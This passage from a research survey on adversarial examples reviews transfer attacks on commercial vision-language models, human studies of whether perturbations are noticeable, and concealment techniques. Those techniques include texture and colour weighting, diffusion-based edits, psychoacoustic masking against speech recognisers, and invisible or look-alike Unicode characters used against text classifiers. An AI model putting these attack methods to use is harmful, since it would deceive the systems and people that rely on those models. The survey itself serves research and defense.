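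Square Attack offers indirect evidence of the same weakness. On VGG-16, its median number of queries was one, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the images. The attack draws those stripes at random, regardless of the image. If random patterns succeed about half the time, at least one fixed pattern must fool the network on about half of the images.

A universal perturbation takes little computation to use, because the attacker finds it once and then just adds it to each input. If it also transfers to the target model, the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor any queries to it.

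### Commercial vision-language models

Most recent work on transfer targets vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. These models have no fixed list of classes, so attackers choose a target image instead of a target label. They alter a source image so that the model describes what is in the target image. As surrogates, they use public image encoders such as CLIP's. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. The attack changes the source image within the budget so that its embedding moves towards the target's.

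M-Attack, one of the strongest of these methods, compares random crops of the source and target images and succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o. Zhao, Li and colleagues introduced its successor, M-Attack-V2, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (February 2026). They found that two heavily overlapping crops of the source still gave almost unrelated gradients. They trace this partly to vision transformers, which cut a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over several crops, aims at the target and a few similar pictures, and adds momentum. Its surrogates are four CLIP encoders with different patch sizes.

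A revised version of the paper tested six commercial models on 100 pairs of source and target images, with a budget of 16/255. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the six models, was also the judge. An attack counted as successful if the judge rated the answer's similarity to the target's content at 0.3 or higher. Under a stricter measure, the answer had to match every keyword that people had written for the target image.

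| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | M-Attack-V2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% | 69% | 20% |
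| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% | 98% | 57% |

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, but the judge does not accept every answer, since AttackVLM, an older method, scored between 0% and 5% on all six models. Under a middle standard, which requires at least half of the keywords, M-Attack-V2 succeeds 50% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 88% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Many answers therefore include only part of the target's content.

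Differences of about ten points between models may mean little. The figures for the smaller budgets come from a separate comparison, where the rates at 16/255 were 68% for GPT-6 Astra and 58% for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 60% and 76% in the main results. A larger test, with 1,000 pairs and without Claude, gave somewhat lower rates of 53% for GPT-6 Astra, 52% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% for GPT-6 Luna, 88% for Gemini and 97% for Grok. M-Attack-V2 still beat the other methods on all five models.

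The choice of surrogates matters as much as it did in 2016. Adding two encoders from outside the CLIP family raised the success rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Targeted attacks can also now transfer with smaller changes. A budget of 16/255 limits the root mean square change to 16 brightness steps, about half of what Liu and colleagues' targeted ensemble attacks used. This is still four times the usual ImageNet budget. The budget alone doesn't determine whether viewers notice the change, and the paper includes a small study of whether they do.

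OpenAI's newer models resist these attacks better than its older ones. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of pairs with GPT-4o and on 96% to 100% with GPT-5, depending on the amount of reasoning. GPT-4o scored those earlier tests, so the drop to about 60% is not a direct comparison, but the keyword scores fell too. More reasoning did not help GPT-5 much. The attack also succeeded on 98% of pairs with o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. Sometimes o3 flagged odd-looking areas and inspected them, but still described something close to the target image. The paper does not cover models released since.

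## Do people really not notice the changes, and does the right answer stay the same?

A perturbation budget limits how much an image can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the change will go unnoticed or that people would still give the image the same label. These are separate questions, because a photograph of a dog with visible grain still shows a dog, while someone who sees a 4 altered to look like a clean 9 may have no reason to suspect a change. Researchers test whether people notice changes by asking them to pick out the altered images, and whether labels stay the same by asking what the images show.

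### Why norms are poor measures of visibility

A norm combines the changes to individual values and ignores where in the image they lie. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation leaves every norm the same, even if it turns a visible outline into faint grain. People also see some parts of an image better than others. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that the eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, and that a small change can look larger in dark regions.

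Norms can also be large when almost nothing seems to have changed. Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 colour picture is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values from 0 to 1. This change has an L-infinity size of 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255, and an L2 length of √96, or about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual 0.5. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows real CIFAR-10 pictures of a dog and a horse that a network misclassified after a slight shift and rotation. In both cases, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83.

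The reverse also happens, and Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants to demonstrate it. Each participant named what was in 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw adversarial examples that were not meant to mislead people. A third saw images with changes of about the same norm, but designed to mislead both people and the network. These are the shares of correct answers:

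| Change | Unaltered images | Not meant to mislead people | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 length of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity size of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 study, a team member edited the digits by hand and changed slightly fewer pixels than the automatic attack did. In the other two studies, the same kind of attack produced both sets of altered images. The main difference was whether the attack raised or lowered the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look.

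The CIFAR-10 changes were large by current standards, about three times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 and twelve times the usual L2 budget. The studies therefore show that images at the same distance can look very different, but not that this happens at 8/255. They also measured how people labeled the images, not whether people noticed the changes. Sharif and colleagues reason that two images must look different if two groups name different objects in them, but are only likely to look similar if the groups name the same object.

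SSIM, which some attacks use to hide their changes, also has problems. The shifted horse scored only 0.36 out of 1 against its original. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. Sharif and colleagues considered setting a separate limit for each image, but nobody had a reliable automatic way to choose the limits. They recommend testing with people as well as using a similarity measure.

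### What viewers notice when they look

Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on M-Attack-V2, their attack on commercial vision-language models. They showed viewers 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". The first two rows below give their results, averaged over ten groups of viewers, and the other two are derived from those results.

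| | Budget 16/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged | 42% | 27.4% |
| Unaltered images flagged by mistake | 2% | 6.9% |
| All images judged correctly | 70% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.9 | about 0.9 |

Viewers in the study by Zhao and colleagues flagged altered images about 21 times as often as unaltered ones at the larger budget, 16/255, and four times as often at 8/255. Viewers who could see no difference would have flagged both kinds equally often. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered images went undetected at 16/255, but that figure means little without knowing how often viewers flagged unaltered images, because a viewer who always answered "clean" would miss every altered image, however obvious the changes.

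The last row gives d′, a measure from signal detection theory that separates viewers' ability to tell the two kinds of image apart from their willingness to say "perturbed". It is calculated as d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of unaltered images flagged), where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means viewers cannot tell the images apart. With values of 1.9 and 0.9, viewers with no preference for either answer would be right about 82% and 67% of the time. The estimate for 16/255 is rough because the share of unaltered images flagged was close to zero. Even so, viewers who were looking for changes could often see them at 16/255 and sometimes at 8/255. People who are not looking would probably notice fewer.

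In a second study, ten participants each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. All 40 had been altered, ten by each of four attacks with a budget of 16/255. Because participants had to pick half the images, the average selection rate was fixed at 50%, and the results can only rank the attacks by how noticeable their changes were. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from the original M-Attack. The L2 norm doesn't fully explain this order either. SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger than AnyAttack's by the paper's L2 measure (0.060 against 0.057), but participants picked its images far less often.

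### Do the changes influence people anyway?

A perturbation could affect what people see even if they would dismiss it as noise. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing people pictures very briefly. Their 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen and saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The team made the perturbations using ten networks and blurred each network's input to imitate the eye. They could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit of 8. The changes were large enough to notice, but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still give the original label.

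A perturbation can also cause mistakes just by making a picture harder to see. To control for this, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer matched the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped ones succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the unflipped version, although the result for spiders and snakes was borderline. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an airplane, and they chose the one the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

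The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has the same design, budget and group sizes as the original study, so it appears to use the same data and not to be an independent replication. The perturbations increased errors by between 4 and 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval). When 50 other people classified the cats and dogs without a time limit, they got 13.5% wrong with the unflipped perturbations and 8.9% wrong with the flipped ones. The team concedes that some of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations covering up useful details.

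Their main experiments used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps and had no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each of the three experiments had almost 400 participants.

- In the first, the attack made one copy of a cat picture look more like a cat to the networks, and the other less like one. People preferred the first copy, but it might simply have been sharper.
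- In the second, one copy had a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The unflipped version looked more distorted, so the team ran a control experiment, which indicated that people were not choosing by distortion.
- In the third, the two copies had perturbations towards two different wrong classes. In some blocks the team asked which copy looked more like the first class, and in others which looked more like the second. Participants' choices changed with the question, which a general preference for one copy cannot explain.

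On average, people chose the copy that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The effect grew with the budget but was reliable even at a budget of 2 brightness steps. At that budget in the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images made it 85.3% of the time.

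These experiments give strong evidence of a small influence, but they measured participants' choices, not whether participants could see the changes. At 2 steps, it is plausible that the changes influenced people who didn't notice them, but at 16 steps many people may have seen a difference between the copies. When participants classified single altered images, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps, so the influence did not amount to a change of label.

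Earlier research on how much people and networks agree used more visible changes and reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a network will give to an adversarial image, including images that look like television static and collages. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, made easier by the limited choice of answers. When its experiments controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. The question-switching experiment partly addresses this objection, because both copies come from the same picture.

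### When the label stops being right

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the labels in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Their most robust model correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the clean versions too.

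The team estimated people's average accuracy over the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, close to the ceiling it had predicted for models from trends in their training. People labelled only 2,629 of the images, and the estimate assumes they would have got the other 7,371 right. It implies an accuracy of about 64% on the images they did label, compared with 44% for GPT-4 on the same images.

The attack explains only part of the 9.5-point shortfall. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on their clean versions. If that means percentage points, people got about 89% of the clean versions right, and roughly three of the 9.5 points come from small pictures that are hard to recognise even without an attack. The sample is also tiny, and the labellers knew the project. The attack targeted a network, so the figure does not measure how well people would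 do against an attack designed to fool them.

The team also classified an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the full test set, were invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently changed the image into a recognisable object of another class. The rest were ambiguous. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore understates how close the model is to human performance, though a large gap remains.

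Two differences may explain why Veerabadran's participants made few mistakes even at twice the budget. Their images had 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 in CIFAR-10, and the attacks targeted different models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made to fool robust networks also mislead people more easily. To fool a network that relies on visible shapes, an attack may have to alter those shapes. If so, labels copied from the original images become less reliable as defences improve, even if the budget stays the same.

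In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper, Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured the size of the smallest successful perturbation and how much of it fell on the pixels people use to recognise the object. As networks have become more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them has taken larger perturbations, but less of each perturbation has fallen on the pixels people use. Adversarial training improved both measures. So did harmonization, which encourages a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. Harmonization also preserved accuracy on ImageNet.

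When a perturbation falls on the features people use, that is a good sign for the network's designer, because it suggests that the network uses them too. But the attack may then also change what people see, so copying the original image's label is risky. Copied labels can be wrong in training as well as in testing. Sharif and colleagues warn that training on every image within a norm limit may teach a network answers that people would reject, and Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks used in training produce invalid images.

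### When the picture changes and the answer does not

The usual adversarial example shows that a model is too sensitive, because its answer changes although the right answer has not. A model can also fail by keeping its answer after the right one has changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. If a test copies the original image's label to the altered image, it counts this error as correct. For instance, on the MNIST digits that Goodfellow compared, an attacker with an L2 budget of 3 could turn a 4 into a 9, and "4" would still be scored as the right answer. Training the model to score well at that budget would make it more prone to the error.

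*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies a related failure, in which people can no longer recognise the picture but the network still gives the original label with nearly full confidence. The attack reverses the usual constraint by keeping the image at least a set L2 distance from the original while lowering the loss for the correct label. In a pilot with CIFAR-10 pictures, five people named the object or answered "cannot tell". For comparison, they also saw pictures with random noise of the same L2 length.

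| L2 distance from the original | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct, attacked images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People correct, attacked images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

Each percentage for the attacked images is based on only 12 to 19 answers, except at a distance of 12, where there were 23. The percentage for the unaltered images is based on 40. The study is too small to tell whether the attack affected people differently from noise, but the gap between people and the network at the largest distances is too large to be due to sampling error. The problem appears far outside the usual budget, since people did as well at a distance of 2.5 as on clean images, and 2.5 is five times the standard L2 limit of 0.5. Most of the pictures also became unrecognisable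 rather than turning into another class, so they are not clear-cut examples of a changed label.

Adversarial training did not help. Borji tested a network that was 45% accurate under an ordinary attack, and the new attack still succeeded every time. Ordinary robustness training trains a network to keep the same answer for images close to each training image, so it does not teach the network to change that answer when the object disappears.

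Robust networks also differ from people on pictures that people can still recognise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures it was used to make, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

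The design partly explains the first result. Whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person, so the average across the four has to be 50%. Those scores therefore show only that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is clear, although the pictures were chosen to be difficult for robust models.

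### What a claim of imperceptibility must state

A sound claim that people do not notice a change needs a test with viewers, and the report of that test should state:

- **The task.** Viewers who can compare an image with its original have an easier job than those who see it alone, and it matters whether they know that some images are altered. Naming the object is a test of labels, not of noticing.
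- **The viewing conditions.** These include the screen, the size of the image, the viewing distance and the time allowed. Elsayed's team gives all four, including an image width of 14.2 degrees of the visual field.
- **The results on unaltered images.** A detection rate needs a false-alarm rate, and a quality rating needs a rating of the originals. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants in one room with a 27-inch monitor rated 25 original images along with 25 from each of three attacks.
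- **The images and the attack.** The norm, the budget, the attack method and the model it targeted all affect how visible the changes are. An average can also hide a few images with obvious changes.
- **The number of viewers and the uncertainty.** With few viewers, a failure to find a difference may only mean that the study was too small to detect one.

If researchers also copy the original labels, they need a separate check that people who have not seen the originals still give those labels.

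## How are perturbations hidden better in images, sound and text?

Norms are poor measures of visibility, so many attacks replace or supplement them with a model of perception, which estimates how visible or audible each change will be. These estimates can be wrong, and researchers have properly tested few of the resulting attacks on people.

### Texture and colour

People notice a speck on a plain wall more readily than one on a cluttered desk. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, built a distance on this fact. They divide the change to each pixel by the standard deviation of the 3 by 3 patch around it:

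D(x′, x) = Σ |δᵢ| / SD(xᵢ)

A change of 0.02 adds 2 to the distance in a nearly flat patch with a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.1 in a busy patch with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attack then solves

maximise P_t(x′) − highest P of any other class, subject to D(x′, x) ≤ D_max

where P_t is the probability the model gives the target class. In each round, the attack picks the 20 pixels that widen this gap most for the distance they add, and changes each by 0.01.

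On CIFAR-10, the new attack fooled the network with changes that had an average distance of 51.98, compared with 92.25 for the saliency map attack. The comparison favours the new attack because it was designed around this distance. The team also printed sample images for readers to judge, but did not report a test with viewers.

Equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equal either. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, changed one colour channel of a pure blue background by 0.2. The change was the same size in each case, but in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences, it measured anything from 3 to 77 depending on the channel. Their attack therefore works in CIELAB:

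minimise L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ α·wᵢ for every pixel i

The weight wᵢ comes from an edge detector and is close to 1 on an edge and close to 0 in a smooth area. For one picture of a tank, the perturbation had an L2 length of 4.45, compared with 1.79 for L-BFGS, yet Bassett and colleagues found it harder to see. The attack fooled Inception v3 on 91 of 100 images with the edge weights and on all 100 without them.

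CIEDE2000 is a later, more complicated colour-difference formula. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual guide to its values, in which people cannot see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one above 2 at a glance. These thresholds apply to a pair of colours, but an attack has to add up the differences over a whole image, so they do not directly show whether people will notice the changes to the image. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that uses CIEDE2000 can make larger changes without making them more visible, and its examples transfer better.

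### Fine detail, main objects and small shifts

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, who are a different group, confine the changes to fine detail. They use a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse structure from its edges and texture, and write φ(x) for the image rebuilt from the coarse part alone. Their attack, SSAH, solves

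minimise λ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ + S(x, x′)

S falls as the network's internal representation of the altered image moves away from that of the original and towards that of a very different image. With the wavelet used in SSAH, φ replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average, so the attack can raise two pixels in a block and lower the other two equally without penalty. On CIFAR-10, SSAH fooled the network on 99.94% of images with an average L2 change of 0.26, compared with 0.39 for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

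SSAH's rule and the texture-weighted distance can give opposite results. SSAH does not penalise a faint checkerboard across a clear sky, but the texture-weighted distance penalises it heavily. Slightly brightening a whole gravel path adds little to the texture-weighted distance, but SSAH penalises it because the block averages change.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, a doctoral thesis (Dai, 2026), limits where the changes go. The black-box Saliency Attack alters only the main object in the picture, because classifiers respond most to that region, and it refines large blocks of change into smaller ones. Less of the picture changes, but viewers also tend to look at the main object, so the changes there have to be slight.

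Other attacks move pixels instead of recolouring them. The attacker gives each pixel a small displacement, often a fraction of a pixel, and penalises differences between neighbouring displacements so that edges bend smoothly. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) shifts only the colour information and leaves the brightness in place. Such a change can have a large norm even when it is hard to see, as with the shifted edge in the previous section.

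### Learned measures of similarity

LPIPS, a widely used measure, feeds both images into a neural network and compares its internal responses. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it as the attacker's budget:

maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to LPIPS(x′, x) ≤ ε

The attack can combine recolouring, shifting and added texture in any way, as long as the network's responses to the image stay similar. This limit is harder to enforce than a limit on a norm because it depends on a network, so clipping values is not enough. One version of the attack takes gradient steps and then searches for a way to bring the image back inside the limit. Another subtracts a penalty from the loss when the image exceeds the limit.

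*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) helps interpret LPIPS values by comparing its attack with two ordinary image edits. With a budget of 8/255, the attack produced an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the same image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The perturbation was visible on close inspection in a minority of images, and the paper does not claim that it is invisible.

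A smaller norm does not guarantee a better LPIPS score. In one comparison in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the attack with the smallest L2 changes scored 0.022, while the paper's own attack scored 0.010 (lower is better). But LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can look for changes that it misses. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures, partly for this reason and partly because the measures often disagree.

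### Changing an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. It can generate an image by starting with pure noise and removing it over many steps. Because the model has learned what images usually look like, an attacker can use it to search among natural-looking images instead of all possible pixel patterns.

DiffAttack, which *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes as the first attack of this kind, alters the model's compressed representation of a picture, known as a latent, and then turns it back into an image. *ScoreAdv* (2025) intervenes during the cleaning instead:

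1. The diffusion model produces a slightly less noisy image.
2. The attack moves that image along the classifier's gradient towards the target class.
3. It blends in an equally noisy copy of a reference picture to preserve the content.
4. The diffusion model cleans the result again, and the process repeats.

These latent attacks score well on automatic measures of similarity. On DISTS, another learned distance, lower scores mean greater similarity to the original. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (November 2026) reports DISTS scores of 0.085 to 0.148 for latent attacks without extra guidance, compared with 0.155 to 0.410 for ordinary transfer attacks.

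*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks that recolour images and three that use diffusion models. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 of the average for real photographs, and none of the six met this standard.

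| Attack | Type | Success rate | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |

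All six attacks failed by a wide margin. AdvPP came closest, with a gap of 1.1 points, but it rarely fooled the classifier. The test was demanding because the classifier had undergone adversarial training, which may have required larger changes, and because participants knew they were looking for modified images.

The Fréchet distance in the last column compares the overall statistics of the altered images with those of real ones, and lower is supposed to be better. It ranks the most obvious attack best and the least obvious one worst. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence against relying on automatic measures, but sample size probably explains part of the ranking. The success rates imply about 2,700 images for Natural Color Fool and only about 240 for AdvPP, and small samples inflate this kind of distance. The other evidence does not have this problem. TOPIQ scores images one at a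 time, and its scores matched people's ratings most consistently out of 15 measures, yet the correlation rarely exceeded 0.3. GPT-4o, tried as a cheap substitute for participants, recognised at least 89% of the altered images from four attacks but only 29% of those from AdvPP.

A diffusion attack that doesn't limit how much the pixels change is not a small-perturbation attack, even if the picture still looks similar. Without that limit, the original label becomes unreliable. DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background, but ACA produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. Dai's SemDiff goes further by starting from random noise and adjusting attributes of the generated picture until a classifier gets it wrong. There is no original photograph with a human label to copy, so someone has to check what each picture shows.

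### Hiding a sound behind a louder one

A loud tone can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to save space, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used it to hide perturbations in recordings. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues then used it to hide perturbations meant to make Lingvo, a leading neural speech recogniser, transcribe a recording as a completely different sentence of their choice.

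They divided each recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second. For each window, they found the loud peaks and calculated a masking threshold θ(k), the level below which a listener should not hear an added sound at frequency k. With p(k) as the level of the perturbation, the attack solves

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels adds no penalty, while one of 46 decibels adds 6 to the sum before averaging. Loud speech raises the threshold, so the perturbation can be fairly strong there but must be very faint in a pause. An L-infinity limit instead allows the same maximum amplitude throughout.

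Solving for both terms at once was difficult, so the team first found a small perturbation that fooled Lingvo, then removed the norm limit and pushed the perturbation below the threshold. They raised α when the attack worked and lowered it when the attack failed. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings.

The team recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones. For comparison, it tested an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that did not use masking.

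| Listeners' response | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the altered clip | not applicable | 66% | 82% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

For single clips, the first row gives a d′ of about 0.14 for the masked attack and 1.3 for the earlier one. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but that does not prove the two kinds of clip sound the same. When listeners could compare two clips, they picked the original 66% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The perturbation was therefore hard to notice in a single clip but still audible.

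These examples never worked after passing through a simulated room with echoes. The team made a more robust version by optimising over many random rooms, and it worked about half the time. But 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for the unaltered clips in the same test.

Later work adapted the attacks to real rooms. *Imperio* (2019) produced examples that worked in different rooms against an older type of recogniser, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, combined masking and room simulation in a single search instead of adjusting the examples afterwards. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) also used masking and tested its attack with a portable speaker and a laptop's built-in microphone.

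Researchers have also used masked perturbations to attack systems that clean up noisy speech. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) includes settings that let the perturbation exceed the masking threshold by up to 40 decibels, or 100 times the amplitude, so using a masking model does not guarantee that an attack is inaudible. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses almost the same penalty to hide perturbations meant to stop speech-synthesis systems from copying the voice in a recording.

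### Text that looks the same

Text consists of separate symbols, so every edit replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol, and readers can usually see the change. Attackers therefore try to preserve either the text's meaning or its appearance.

To preserve the meaning, they replace words with synonyms or rephrase whole sentences. An attack on a classifier might find the words that affect its score most and try synonyms for those first. The result can read normally, but Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, point out that people often notice odd wording. Their own attacks preserve the appearance by exploiting the difference between the character codes a computer stores and the text it displays:

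- **Invisible characters**, such as a space of zero width, add codes that take up no room on the screen.
- **Look-alike letters**, or homoglyphs, replace a letter with a near-identical one from another alphabet. After one Latin "a" in "paypal" became a Cyrillic one, Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father".
- **Reordering codes** make text appear in a different order from the stored one, so an account number stored as 4321 can appear as 1234.
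- **Deletion codes** add a character and then a backspace that removes it from the display.

A language model receives character codes rather than the displayed text. An unfamiliar code may become an "unknown" symbol or split a familiar word into meaningless pieces. Boucher and colleagues used only the model's outputs to search for the most damaging edits, starting with random candidates and repeatedly combining and improving them.

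With up to five edits per sentence, look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-content classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the software discarded them before the model received the text. In a targeted attack on a Facebook model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, five edits produced the chosen label up to 80% of the time. With no edits the rate was about 33%, because one of the three target labels was already the correct one. When the model returned only the label, without probabilities, the attack's success rate still reached 79.6%.

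Criminals used invisible characters in 2018 to get malicious links past Microsoft's filters for Office 365, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tests 24 such characters against commercial text services.

Cleaning up the input works well against most of these edits. Software can strip invisible characters, carry out the deletions and store the text in the order it appears. Look-alike characters are harder to remove because Unicode, the standard set of character codes, contains more than 140,000 characters. Boucher and colleagues also tried turning the text into a picture and reading it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack on a translation model, and most of the look-alike attacks. It also lowered the model's translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the picture. None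 of these defenses would stop a synonym attack, which uses only ordinary words.

Current language models recognise many look-alike characters without such help. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) still found some that people could read but popular chatbots could not, including a variant of the digit 7 that Gemini failed to recognise.

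### What better concealment costs

Concealment and success often conflict when an attacker adjusts a single method, and Dai describes them as basically contradictory goals. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, one form of guidance strengthens the attack but raises LPIPS by 0.019 to 0.028 at a low setting and by 0.043 to 0.060 at a higher one. The conflict does not hold as a rule across methods. In tests by Fazlija and colleagues, cAdv was both easier to spot and less successful than DiffAttack, and the team found no correlation between concealment and either success or transfer.

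*IDATA* (2026) argues that dropping the norm limit can improve both transfer and concealment. It says norm-limited examples often overfit the surrogate and stop working after routine image processing. The ratings Fazlija and colleagues collected give reason to doubt the concealment claim unless it has been tested with viewers.

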